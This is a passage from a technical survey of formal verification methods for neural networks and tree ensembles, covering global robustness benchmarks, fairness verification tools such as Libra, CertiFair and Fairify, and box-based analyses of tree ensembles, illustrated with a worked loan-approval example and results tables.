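| MNIST-F | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23–27 |
| MNIST-C | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6–8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28–31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23–24 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 (61%) unsolved. With random splits, SABRE added only 116.

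CIFAR was the exception to SABRE's advantage, and the result depended on how much the two images could differ. When pixels could differ by 1/256, splitting individual units solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At 2/256, SABRE solved 10, against 8 and 11 for the other two methods. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input distances produce small differences throughout the network, so splitting those differences gains little. The CIFAR network also has more unstable units than the other image networks, which reduces the effect of each split. They suggest combining both kinds of split but have not yet worked out when a verifier should switch between them.

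In a further experiment, the problems became harder as more inputs were allowed to differ between the two runs. SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems when an eighth of the inputs could differ, and 24 when all of them could. The average number of unstable units rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068.

### How much of the input space these proofs cover

All these properties are global in form, because both inputs vary, but some of the domains are small. In SABRE's MNIST and CIFAR problems, both images must lie in a box around one seed image, and no pixel may differ from the seed by more than 12/256. For a digit with 784 pixels, the box is at most about one part in 10^806 of the space of possible images. The distance between the two images is at most 3/256, so eight steps of that size cross even the largest box. A proof for such a box is stronger than local robustness at the seed, because it covers every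 pair of nearby images in the box, but it provides no information about a different digit. For ACAS Xu, Fukuda and colleagues used the input ranges from the original benchmark's properties and let each scaled input differ by up to 0.1.

TwoSafe's domains for Law, LHC and HAR are the full scaled ranges of all inputs, but its ACAS Xu domain covers only about one part in 5,000 of the operating range. The angles between the aircraft can take any value, while the distance and the two speeds are confined to ranges about 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05 wide. Each input's full range is about 1 wide after scaling. Within the domain, the other aircraft is far away and slow while one's own is fast. This leaves out close encounters, where a sudden change of advice would matter most.

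Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's exact method, described in the previous section, handled a network with 2,077 neurons over all possible images, although for some changes its bounds were too high to cover realistic images. Wang and colleagues also covered the whole input domain, for networks with up to 5,824 hidden units, but bounded only the change in output. The largest network for which TwoSafe proved that confident decisions are stable over the full domain has 500 hidden units.

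### The gap to local verification

Local verifiers are tested on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, most of which concern properties of single runs. The ACAS Xu networks, among the hardest in TwoSafe's tests, are among the smaller entries, with about 13,000 parameters each. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100 have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the largest entry, VGGNet16, has 138 million. The tools can't necessarily verify every network entered, and some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Still, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108.

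Many of these problems are fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551 of them. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs without splitting. RaVeN, which also works without splitting, solved only 14% of SABRE's problems. The two sets are not directly comparable, since their designers chose the difficulty, but local problems are easier to verify in one respect: their input boxes are small, so many units are stable and need no relaxation.

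The contest also includes a few single-run properties that must hold over an entire domain. One benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controller holds in every state the system can reach within given limits. Its networks have two to six inputs and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. This suggests that the size of the domain accounts for part of the gap, apart from the difficulty of comparing two runs.

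The gap may also be partly due to a lack of attention. Athavale and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for global robustness and had to assemble their own. Until 2026, the contest's file format could not express a property of several runs of the same network, so anyone who wanted to enter one had to combine the copies into one network by hand. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes this restriction. The 2026 contest included two sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems that are available only in the new format, one of them on monotonicity. The developers of PyRAT, which finished third, extended it to properties of several runs by using zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks.

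## Dividing the input space to verify the fairness of neural networks

Fairness is harder to verify than local robustness because the verifier has to check the whole input domain. It is easier to verify than global robustness, however, because the two inputs being compared share most of their features. Under the strict definition, they differ only in the sensitive ones, which usually take only a few values. A verifier can therefore fix a pair of sensitive values, such as man and woman, and use the same variables for all other features in both runs of the network. For the Adult dataset, which has 13 features, a global robustness query needs 26 variables because every feature may differ slightly between the two inputs. A fairness query about race needs only 14, one for each of the twelve shared features and two for race.

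A verifier can safely divide the input domain when checking fairness if it cuts only along features that both people in a pair share. Each pair then lies entirely in one part, so the network is fair on the whole domain exactly when it is fair on each part, and different processors can check the parts at the same time. When checking global robustness, by contrast, a cut can separate two nearby inputs and hide a violation.

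### The loan network in five parts

The loan network from the previous two sections approves an applicant if the score max(0, x + g − 4) − 1 is above 0, where *x* is income in thousands of dollars and *g* is 1 for men and 0 for women. Men therefore need an income above $4,000, while women need more than $5,000. A verifier can prove most of this by bounding the scores of men and women separately.

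| Income (thousands) | Man's score | Woman's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.9 | −1 to −0.1 | −1 | fair: both rejected |
| 3.9 to 4.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −1 to −0.9 | undecided |
| 4.1 to 4.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.9 to −0.1 | unfair: only the man approved |
| 4.9 to 5.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | undecided |
| 5.1 to 10 | 1.1 to 6 | 0.1 to 5 | fair: both approved |

These bounds prove that the network is fair on 88% of the income range and unfair on 8%. The undecided parts surround the two incomes at which a decision changes. Further cuts shrink these parts but never remove them, because separate bounds can prove a part fair only if everyone in it gets the same decision. If men and women both needed more than 4,000 dollars, the network would be fair, but a part with incomes on both sides of 4,000 would still be undecided. The process could end only if incomes were always whole dollars,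 because a cut could then fall between two possible values.

To determine whether the network is fair in such a part of the input space, the verifier has to compare the two runs directly. A decision boundary at a particular income then causes no problem, because the man and the woman have the same income and are always on the same side of it. This reasoning assumes that similar people have identical non-sensitive features, so it fails if the fairness definition also compares people whose incomes differ slightly.

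### Libra's exact analysis

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, introduced Libra, which combines quickly computed bounds with an exact analysis. The user supplies a ReLU network, the sensitive features and, optionally, a region of interest. Two further settings limit the computation. *U* is the maximum number of hidden units whose state may remain unknown in a part of the input space, and *L* is the smallest width to which Libra may cut a feature's range.

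Libra starts with the whole input domain as a single part and bounds the values of the network's units. If only one class is possible, the part is fair. If at most *U* units could be either active or inactive, Libra keeps the part for exact analysis. Otherwise, it halves the part along a non-sensitive feature and repeats these steps on each half. It excludes any part that it would have to cut more finely than *L*.

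Libra's exact analysis works backwards from each class to compute the inputs in the part that lead to it, considering both states of every unknown unit. It then drops the sensitive feature and checks whether the regions for different classes overlap. In the loan example, approval requires an income above 4 for men and above 5 for women. Without gender, incomes above 4 can lead to approval and incomes up to 5 can lead to rejection. These ranges overlap from 4 to 5, which is exactly where gender affects the decision.

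Urban and colleagues illustrate the limits with a network that decides on credit from the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra proves that age makes no difference for amounts up to 0.5 and finds that it does between 0.54 and 0.75. It excludes amounts above 0.75, a quarter of the domain, from the analysis. Libra's verdicts are exact for the parts it analyses, but its estimate of the percentage of biased inputs can be too high because it measures a box drawn around each biased region.

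To test whether Libra detects known bias, networks with 17 inputs and 20 hidden units were trained on two versions of the German Credit data. The fair version took the largest age group and copied each of its members into every other age group with the same outcome. The biased version gave bad ratings to some people aged 60 or over who had requested more than 1,000 euros. Libra analysed the whole domain. For loans above 1,000 euros, the inputs on which age affected the decision made up a median of 23% of the domain for networks trained on biased data, and about 7% for networks trained on fair data. None of the networks was completely fair, even those trained on data without any discrimination.

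Among COMPAS defendants younger than 25, race affected the decision on about three times as much of the domain when the training data contained deliberate racial bias. Among men, age affected the decision on about 7% of the domain with either version of the data, although nobody had added any age bias.

The share of the domain that Libra can analyse falls quickly as networks grow. On Adult, with a limit of 13 hours, it covered 99.9% of the domain for a network with 20 hidden units, 61% for one with 80 and 24% for one with 320. For a network with 1,280 hidden units, it ran out of time without a result. The size of the domain matters even more than the size of the network. When Urban and colleagues restricted the analysis to single, white, blue-collar workers in the private sector aged 53 or younger, Libra covered over 99.9% of that group in seven minutes, even for the largest network. However,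 this group occupies only 0.009% of the domain, and Libra proved each part of it fair by showing that everyone in that part gets the same decision.

Coverage also depends on the settings. For a network with 20 hidden units trained on Japanese credit data, the least computationally demanding configuration covered 15% of the domain in 8 seconds, while a more precise one covered all of it in 17 minutes.

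### CertiFair and people who are only similar

Libra compares only people whose non-sensitive features are identical. CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) also accepts a tolerance for each feature. It joins two copies of the network into a product network and creates one partition for each combination of categorical values. It then passes each partition to PeregriNN, a sound and complete solver that refines a linear relaxation until it finds a proof or a real counterexample. CertiFair reports the percentage of partitions without a counterexample.

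The table shows the results for ordinarily trained networks, which had two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for German Credit. The Law School data concerns whether students pass the bar exam.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Partitions certified, other features identical | Partitions certified, numerical features may differ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 14.8% | 8.6% |
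| COMPAS | 68.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 34.2% | 6.9% |

The German Credit figures match 12 and 7 partitions out of 81. A partition counts as uncertified whether it contains one violation or many, and a rare combination of categories counts as much as a common one.

The last column describes a much stricter property, because a numerical feature with a tolerance must never change the decision within a certified partition. Dividing the domain by category therefore cannot avoid decision boundaries when age or income affects the decision within a category, as it does in most useful classifiers. For the COMPAS network, the certified share is the same with and without a tolerance, which suggests that the network passes the strict fairness test only in partitions where it gives everyone the same decision.

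On Adult, the certified share rises from 1.8% to 6.4% when the check allows small differences. It should not rise, because doing so adds pairs to the comparison and removes none. The two checks must have differed in something else, such as the networks, the partitions or the time available.

Khedr and Shoukry also used the Adult dataset to compare local and global checks. With numerical features scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, they certified fairness around every training example they checked, but in only 66% of the partitions of the whole domain. This gap supports their argument against relying on local checks. The global share was 6.4% at a tolerance of 0.05 and, puzzlingly, only 6.6% at 0.02. A larger tolerance can only add violations for a single network, so these figures probably come from different networks.

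### Fairify and pruning within partitions

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) aimed to verify networks that developers had already built. They gathered 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons each, most of them from Kaggle. Eight of the networks use the Bank Marketing dataset to predict whether a customer will open a term deposit, five use German Credit and twelve use Adult.

The general-purpose SMT solver Z3 could reach a verdict on only one of the 25 networks in 30 hours when given the whole network and domain at once. Dividing the domain helped only when combined with simplifying the network separately for each partition. This simplification is possible because many hidden units are inactive throughout a small part of the domain.

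Fairify takes a network, a fairness query, a maximum partition width and time limits. After dividing the domain, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the input of every hidden unit. In the loan network, incomes from 0 to 3 never activate the hidden unit, so Fairify can delete it. Incomes from 5 to 10 always activate it, so Fairify can replace it with a linear function. Both changes leave every decision in the partition unchanged.

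Fairify then uses the solver to check whether each remaining unit can be active, given the bounds on the previous layer. If both steps use the same bounds, the second should find no more inactive units, because interval arithmetic already gives the exact maximum of a single weighted sum. Even so, pruning removed an average of 76% to 96% of the neurons in the Bank networks, but only 11% to 29% in the five smallest Adult networks.

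Fairify gives Z3 100 seconds to check the pruned network for violations. If Z3 returns no answer, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, removes more units that were never active and seem unlikely to become active, and gives Z3 another 100 seconds. This second round of pruning can change the network's decisions, so a proof obtained after it applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original, which would mean using differently pruned copies for different partitions.

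Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify proved 19 networks unfair and none fair, leaving 6 undecided. With an hour, smaller partitions and longer solver limits, it proved three of those six unfair. These totals leave out much of what Fairify found for individual partitions. The table gives some of the 30-minute results, with age as the sensitive feature for Bank, sex for German Credit and race for Adult.

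| Network | Neurons | Partitions | Refuted | Proved | Undecided | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 6 | 35 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank 4 | 318 | 510 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 473 |
| German 3 | 23 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| German 4 | 24 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 0 |
| German 5 | 138 | 201 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Adult 9 | 12 | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 15,259 |
| Adult 4 | 221 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15,992 |

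German 3 and German 4 both count as refuted, although Fairify found violations in 97% of the partitions of one and 1% of the other. On Adult, Fairify always settled fewer than 5% of the partitions. Because it checks partitions in random order, the settled ones give a rough idea of the rest, but time limits may bias the sample towards partitions that are easy to solve.

Some of the violations involve unlikely people. In one pair, which Biswas and Rajan describe as differing only in race, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. Such a violation still disproves global fairness, but it may never affect a real applicant.

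Fairify can also allow a tolerance on some non-sensitive features. It does not cut along these features, since a cut could separate two people who must be compared, so the partitions are larger. In two sets of queries with such tolerances, it refuted fairness for 21 and 22 of the 25 networks. High counts are to be expected because such queries are strict.

### What "undecided" means in each tool

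The three tools would describe the loan network in different ways. Libra would analyse the whole income range and find bias on 10% of it. CertiFair would report that 0% is certified, because gender is the only categorical feature and the single remaining partition contains a violation. Fairify, with partitions 1,000 dollars wide, would refute one partition, prove the other nine and call the network unfair. (Fairify's query ignores scores of exactly 0, so it would overlook the woman who earns exactly 5,000 dollars.)

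Their undecided results are not comparable either. Libra's undecided share is the volume of the parts that it excluded or did not finish, which may be entirely fair. CertiFair's percentage has no undecided category, so it does not distinguish refuted partitions from any left undecided. Because its solver is complete, only a time limit could leave a partition undecided. In Fairify, a partition is undecided if the solver fails on it twice, while a whole network is undecided if no violation was found and some partitions remain unsettled. German 5 is undecided in this sense, even though Fairify never attempted 94% of its partitions.

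### Newer results on the same networks

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, tested Fairify's 25 networks with PyCT, a tool that alternates between running a program and solving constraints. PyCT runs the network on one person's data and records which hidden units are active. It then uses a solver to look for a new value of the sensitive feature that would change one of these states, and runs the network again with that value. It repeats this until the decision changes or no options remain, then moves on to the next person.

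Starting from up to 1,500 people per network, PyCT found violations in 23 of the 25 networks. Fairify found them in 19, but the comparison is not entirely fair because PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel and sometimes took hours. A longer Fairify run found violations in 22. All three tools have results for five of the Adult networks, which came from the work on Libra, but Libra checked gender while the other two checked race.

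| Hidden units | Libra: share of domain analysed, up to 13 hours | Fairify: share of partitions settled, 30 minutes | Fairify's verdict | PyCT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.63% | refuted | refuted, 3 min |
| 12 | 99% | 4.63% | refuted | refuted, 2 min |
| 20 | 89% | 0.09% | refuted | refuted, 34 s |
| 40 | 37% | 0% | undecided | refuted, 28 min |
| 45 | 50% | 0.04% | undecided, refuted in the longer run | refuted, 8 min |

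PyCT was better at finding a single violation but provides no information about the rest of the domain. Libra covered far more of the domain but took much longer.

PyCT found no violations in German 4, even after testing it from all 1,500 starting points for over 14 hours. Fairify had found violations in two of 201 partitions for the same network, which shows the advantage of searching a whole domain instead of only near known people. Together, the results show that at least 24 of the 25 networks are unfair. Neither tool has settled the remaining network, German 5, which has 138 neurons. Since at most one network was fair, Fairify's failure to prove any network fair is weak evidence about its ability to find proofs.

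Huang and colleagues also estimated discrimination by sampling. In each of 100 rounds, they drew 100 people from the data and randomly changed the sensitive feature. Six networks showed no discrimination in these tests, but PyCT or Fairify found violations in five of them.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) bounds the scores of each group separately, as in the first table of this section, and often finishes within seconds where Fairify times out after 30 minutes. Kim, Wang and Wang also ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification contest, on two joined copies of a network, and it found counterexamples in seconds. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies both SMT and mixed-integer solvers to two copies of a network that share their non-sensitive inputs.

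Testing whether a verifier can prove fairness requires networks that are fair. Huang and colleagues made five by setting all weights from the age input to zero in the German Credit networks. They checked these with PyFair, an extension of PyCT that searches over both people at once and can prove fairness if it exhausts every possibility. Within 30 minutes, PyFair proved only the two smallest networks fair. The 24-neuron network took 40 seconds, and the 23-neuron network took almost the full 30 minutes. One can see from the zero weights that age has no effect in any of the five networks, but PyFair does not use this shortcut.

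*Correct-By-Construction* uses Fairify to prove that neural networks are fair before training, when their weights are tiny random numbers. Fairness is relatively easy to prove at that stage, but the networks have not yet learned to make useful decisions.

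## Verifying decision trees and tree ensembles through their boxes

A decision tree already divides the input space into regions. For a neural network, the verifier has to choose the divisions, and some regions can stay undecided however small they are. Each internal node of a tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for example by testing whether income is at most 4,000 dollars. The results determine a path to a leaf, which holds a prediction. All inputs that follow the same path form a box, with one interval for each feature, and get the same prediction.

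Developers usually combine many trees into an ensemble, which predicts better than a single tree. A random forest trains its trees independently on random samples of the data, then averages their outputs or counts their votes. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Naik, Garg and colleagues note in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) that tree ensembles are common for tabular data, especially in finance.

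### A loan model with three trees

Suppose three trees vote on each loan application and the majority decides.

- Tree 1 has three paths. It approves incomes above 4,000 dollars. At lower incomes, it approves applicants with savings above 20,000 dollars and rejects the rest.
- Tree 2 has four paths. It approves incomes above 4,000 dollars and, at lower incomes, savings above 50,000 dollars. Of the remaining applicants, it approves those who earn more than 3,000 dollars and rejects the others.
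- Tree 3 has two paths. It approves men and rejects women.

Every applicant follows one path in each tree, so there are at most 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of paths. Half of them are impossible. For example, one path in tree 1 requires an income above 4,000 dollars and one path in tree 2 requires an income of at most 3,000 dollars, so no applicant can follow both. The 12 possible combinations correspond to six ranges of income and savings, each for men and for women.

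| Income (thousands) | Savings (thousands) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | up to 20 | reject | reject | rejected | rejected |
| up to 3 | 20 to 50 | approve | reject | approved | rejected |
| 3 to 4 | up to 20 | reject | approve | approved | rejected |
| 3 to 4 | 20 to 50 | approve | approve | approved | approved |
| up to 4 | above 50 | approve | approve | approved | approved |
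| above 4 | any | approve | approve | approved | approved |

The model discriminates where trees 1 and 2 disagree, because tree 3 then has the deciding vote. Running the model on one applicant from each of the 12 boxes shows its decision for every possible applicant, even though income and savings are continuous and have no upper limit.

A ReLU network also divides its input space into finitely many pieces, one for each possible combination of active and inactive units. But its output varies within each piece, and the pieces can have slanted sides. Boxes are much easier to handle because a program can find where two of them overlap just by comparing their intervals, one feature at a time.

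### How the combinations multiply

If every path in a tree has *d* tests, the tree has 2^d paths. An ensemble of *B* such trees has 2^(d·B) combinations of paths (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*). For 13 trees of depth 6, that is about 3 × 10^23. The number can be large even when the trees are shallow. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) gives the example of 100 trees with two paths each, which have 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

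Many of these combinations are impossible, and the thresholds limit how many remain. The loan model compares income with two thresholds, savings with two and gender with one. These divide the input space into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. All applicants in a cell get the same result on every test and follow the same path through each tree, so the model has at most 18 boxes. Adding trees that use the same thresholds would not change this limit.

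The number of boxes depends on the number of features tested as well as the number of trees. A feature with *m* thresholds multiplies the number of boxes by m + 1. If the 100 two-path trees test five features, with 20 thresholds for each, they have at most 21^5 boxes, or about four million, and a computer can check all of them. If each tree tests a different feature, however, all 2^100 combinations of paths are possible.

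### Boxes that cover every unstable input

Calzavara and colleagues use this structure to verify the absence of causal discrimination. They call an input stable if no change to its sensitive features alters the decision. Their method begins with a data-independent stability analysis, which examines the trees themselves and needs no test data. The analysis takes an ensemble and a set of sensitive features and returns a set of boxes, *U*. Every unstable input must lie in at least one of these boxes, which may also contain stable inputs.

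To prove that the model is fair in some region, a verifier checks that the region does not touch any box in *U*. In the loan model, the unstable applicants fill two boxes:

- income up to 3,000 dollars and savings between 20,000 and 50,000 dollars
- income between 3,000 and 4,000 dollars and savings up to 20,000 dollars

The region of incomes above 4,000 dollars touches neither box, so the model is fair there. The model may also be fair in a region that touches a box, because the box may be larger than necessary.

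### Two ways to compute the boxes

Calzavara and colleagues describe two existing tools that can perform the stability analysis. One is VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, which lists all possible path combinations. It starts with the whole input domain and follows each path of the first tree, which narrows the domain to a box. Within that box, it follows each path of the second tree, and so on. It abandons a combination as soon as the box is empty.

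A fairness check then compares the finished boxes in pairs. If two boxes have different predictions and overlap on every non-sensitive feature, they contain two people who differ only in sensitive features but get different decisions, so the method adds both boxes to *U*.

This can flag too many inputs. The loan network from earlier sections, which approves men above 4,000 dollars and women above 5,000, is equivalent to a decision tree with four leaves. The box of approved men and the box of rejected women overlap in income between 4,000 and 5,000 dollars. Adding both boxes in full flags a man who earns 9,000 dollars, although a woman with the same income also gets the loan. Keeping only the overlap would make the result exact.

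Calzavara and colleagues used the other tool, the resilience verifier from *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021), in their own implementation. It works with symbolic attacks. A symbolic attack is a pair of boxes, one containing the original inputs and the other containing what an attacker can turn them into. For fairness, the imaginary attacker can change the sensitive features at will.

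The verifier first collects the attacks that change the prediction of at least one tree, since an ensemble cannot change its decision if none of its trees does. It then examines each attack in turn:

- If the ensemble is certain to make the same decision in both boxes, the verifier discards the attack.
- If the possible decisions in the two boxes have nothing in common, it keeps the attack as a confirmed source of instability.
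- Otherwise, it splits the attack at one of the thresholds and examines the parts.

In the loan model, only tree 3 tests gender, so the search starts with two attacks, one that changes any applicant's gender from female to male and one that does the reverse. Splitting at an income of $4,000 settles the upper part, where trees 1 and 2 approve everyone. Splitting the lower part at savings of $50,000 settles the applicants with more savings than that. Two more splits, at an income of $3,000 and savings of $20,000, leave only the two unstable boxes.

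The verifier can stop at any time and return the attacks it has confirmed and those it has not yet settled. If it stopped after the first cut, it would return all incomes up to 4,000 dollars. This range is much larger than necessary, but it includes every unstable applicant and is enough to prove fairness above 4,000 dollars. A complete list of path combinations gives no such intermediate result. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version of VoTE that also starts with a coarse region and refines it tree by tree only when a check is inconclusive.

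### What VoTE could enumerate

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on models that predict whether two vehicles will collide. The models have six inputs and 20 to 25 trees. Checking local robustness around 3,000 test examples took 69 seconds for 25 boosted trees of depth 10 and 286 seconds for a random forest of the same size. They also checked that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 over the whole input domain. This took almost two and a half hours for 25 boosted trees of depth 15. The softmax function already guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly measures how long a full enumeration takes.

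On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs each, VoTE could list all the boxes only for ensembles of up to four trees of depth 10. With five trees, it had not finished after 72 hours. The trees had few features in common, so few combinations of their leaves were impossible.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that local robustness checks took longer for random forests than for boosted trees, by about a factor of ten, though the models also differed in depth and number of trees. The paper found that verification time grows exponentially with model size.

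### Resilience

The 2021 work developed its stability analysis for a different problem, which is that the share of test examples a model classifies both correctly and robustly depends on which examples are in the test set.

If applicants can misstate their income by up to 100 dollars, tree 1 of the loan model is robust for an applicant with 10,000 dollars in savings and an income of 4,150 dollars, because every income they could claim leads to the same decision. It is not robust for an applicant with the same savings and an income of 4,080 dollars. If the test set contains the first applicant but not the second, the tree looks more robust than it is.

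Calzavara and colleagues call a model resilient on a test example if it is robust there and stable at every point in a chosen neighbourhood. With a neighbourhood of 100 dollars in either direction, tree 1 is not resilient for the first applicant, because incomes between 4,050 and 4,100 dollars are unstable. The share of resilient examples cannot exceed the share of robust ones. To measure the share of resilient examples, the verifier checks whether each example's neighbourhood touches any box in *U*.

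To see how much the results depend on chance, they made 100 alternative versions of each test set by moving every example to a random point in its neighbourhood. For a seven-tree random forest trained to diagnose breast cancer, robustness ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%, while accuracy varied only between 94.1% and 95.6%.

Measuring resilience can also reverse the ranking of two models. The following figures compare two single trees of depth 5 trained on the same cancer data, one in the ordinary way and one with TREANT, an algorithm designed to make trees robust.

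| Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| TREANT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The verifier reports only a lower bound on resilience, but in both cases a search for vulnerable neighbours gave the same figure, so the bounds are exact. TREANT made the tree more robust on the test examples but less robust on nearby inputs.

Resilience covers only small boxes around test examples, but the underlying stability analysis covers the whole input space. Calzavara and colleagues point out that this analysis can turn any classifier into one that is globally robust in the sense of Leino and colleagues. The new classifier abstains in the boxes of *U* and otherwise gives the original answer.

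With 20 parallel threads, the full analysis of depth-3 trees trained on diabetes data took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17. For the 17-tree ensemble, the estimates of robustness and resilience had almost stopped improving after 120 rounds of splitting.

### Growing simple conditions for fairness

The verifier described so far checks regions that an auditor proposes. Calzavara and colleagues also give a synthesis algorithm that finds regions automatically. It looks for short conditions, such as "salary above 4,000 dollars", that describe regions outside all the boxes in *U*. Subtracting the boxes from the input space would also be correct, but it could leave too many fragments for anyone to interpret.

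It begins with conditions that contain a single test, taken from the edges of the boxes. The two boxes of the loan model give six:

- income up to 3,000 dollars, above 3,000 or above 4,000
- savings up to 20,000 dollars, above 20,000 or above 50,000

The algorithm compares each condition with every box. "Income above 4,000" and "savings above 50,000" touch neither box, so the algorithm has proved them fair. The other four conditions each touch a box, so the algorithm combines them in pairs in the next round. Two pairs touch neither box: "income above 3,000 and savings above 20,000", and "income up to 3,000 and savings up to 20,000". Two other pairs still touch a box, and the rest are contradictory. No further combinations are possible, so the algorithm ends with four conditions proved fair.

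A condition that has been proved fair needs no additional tests, because every part of a fair region is also fair. The algorithm therefore finds the simplest conditions first. For incomes up to $10,000 and savings up to $100,000, the first round covers 80% of the range and the second raises this to 89%. The model discriminates in the remaining 11%.

Stopping early is sound because the algorithm checks each condition separately against all the boxes in *U*. A user who stops after the first round misses some fair regions but never gets a condition that includes an unfair one. Stopping early is often necessary because the number of candidates can grow exponentially.

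Calzavara and colleagues prove that if the algorithm runs to the end, its conditions together cover everything outside the boxes, and they call the algorithm complete. However, the conditions cover every fair input only if *U* contains no stable inputs. In the earlier example, comparing whole boxes flagged a man who earns 9,000 dollars, so no condition would cover him.

### How much the conditions cover

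They tested the method on random forests with 5, 9 or 13 trees of depth 5 or 6, with sex as the sensitive feature. Adult contains census records, German contains loan applicants, and Health contains records of 166,842 people with 95 features. The algorithm stopped after six rounds, so no condition had more than six tests. For the smallest and largest forests, the table shows the share of the test set and of 100,000 random inputs that satisfies at least one condition.

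| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Test set proved fair | Random inputs proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 5 | 81.1% | 99.7% | 65.2% |
| Adult | 13 | 6 | 84.0% | 99.4% | 76.5% |
| German | 5 | 5 | 72.0% | 77.0% | 65.1% |
| German | 13 | 6 | 73.0% | 58.5% | 42.9% |
| Health | 5 | 5 | 80.1% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Health | 13 | 6 | 81.0% | 98.0% | 74.1% |

Each condition is proven, but these percentages are estimates from samples. The random inputs better represent the whole input space, while the test set shows how many realistic people the proofs cover. The difference is large for Adult, where the proofs cover almost everyone in the test set but miss a quarter to a third of the random inputs. Inputs without a proof may still be free of discrimination, because the boxes in *U* may contain stable inputs.

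Stopping after six rounds made little difference. In 16 of the 18 forests, the conditions already covered every sampled input outside the boxes. The other two, German forests with 9 and 13 trees of depth 6, needed a seventh round.

Most of the proofs are short. In the largest forests, conditions with at most two tests covered almost all the Health inputs that had no sign of instability. Four tests were enough for over 90% of such inputs on Adult, and five for about 80% on German. The total number of conditions grew exponentially with the number of rounds on Adult and German, but ten conditions covered about 90% of the provably fair people in the Adult and Health test sets, and 20 covered 80% in the German one. On random inputs, 20 conditions covered over 90% for Health, about 60% for German and only about 30% for Adult.

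The condition that covered the most people in the German training data applies to applicants who have no checking account, have savings on record and have no other instalment plans. Changing the sex of such an applicant never changes the predicted credit risk. The next condition covers loans of 250 to 7,464.50 marks to people with no checking account and an acceptable credit history. The top five conditions all require that the applicant has no checking account, so they provide no information about applicants who have one.

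Six rounds on the largest forests took about 30 minutes for Adult, five minutes for German and 13 seconds for Health. Running time grew exponentially with the number of trees, their depth and the number of rounds. The analysis gives partial guarantees for models that are not fair everywhere. Calzavara and colleagues contrast this with an earlier solver-based method that could only classify a whole model as fair or unfair, and that verified just 2 of 40 models as fair.

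### Searching for the highest output

Another approach bounds an ensemble's output without listing its boxes. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) do this in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* with Veritas, a tool that searches for the input with the highest or lowest output under given constraints.

In the loan model, each vote for approval counts as +1 and each vote for rejection as −1, so a positive total score means approval. We want the lowest possible score for applicants who earn more than $3,000 and have more than $20,000 in savings. Adding the lowest value in each tree gives −3, but this sum includes leaves that such applicants cannot reach. On the leaves they can reach, trees 1 and 2 each contribute +1, and tree 3 contributes at least −1. The score is therefore at least 1, which proves that all these applicants get the loan, whatever their gender.

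When such a simple calculation is not enough, Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time. To maximize the output, it estimates how high each partial choice could go by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value each remaining tree could contribute, counting only leaves whose boxes overlap the region already chosen. Veritas always extends the choice with the highest estimate. Because the estimates are never too low, the first complete choice to have the highest estimate gives the true maximum.

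If time runs out, the best estimate is still an upper bound on the output. To find a lower bound, Veritas gives less weight to the optimistic part of the estimate, so it reaches complete choices sooner. Each complete choice corresponds to a real input.

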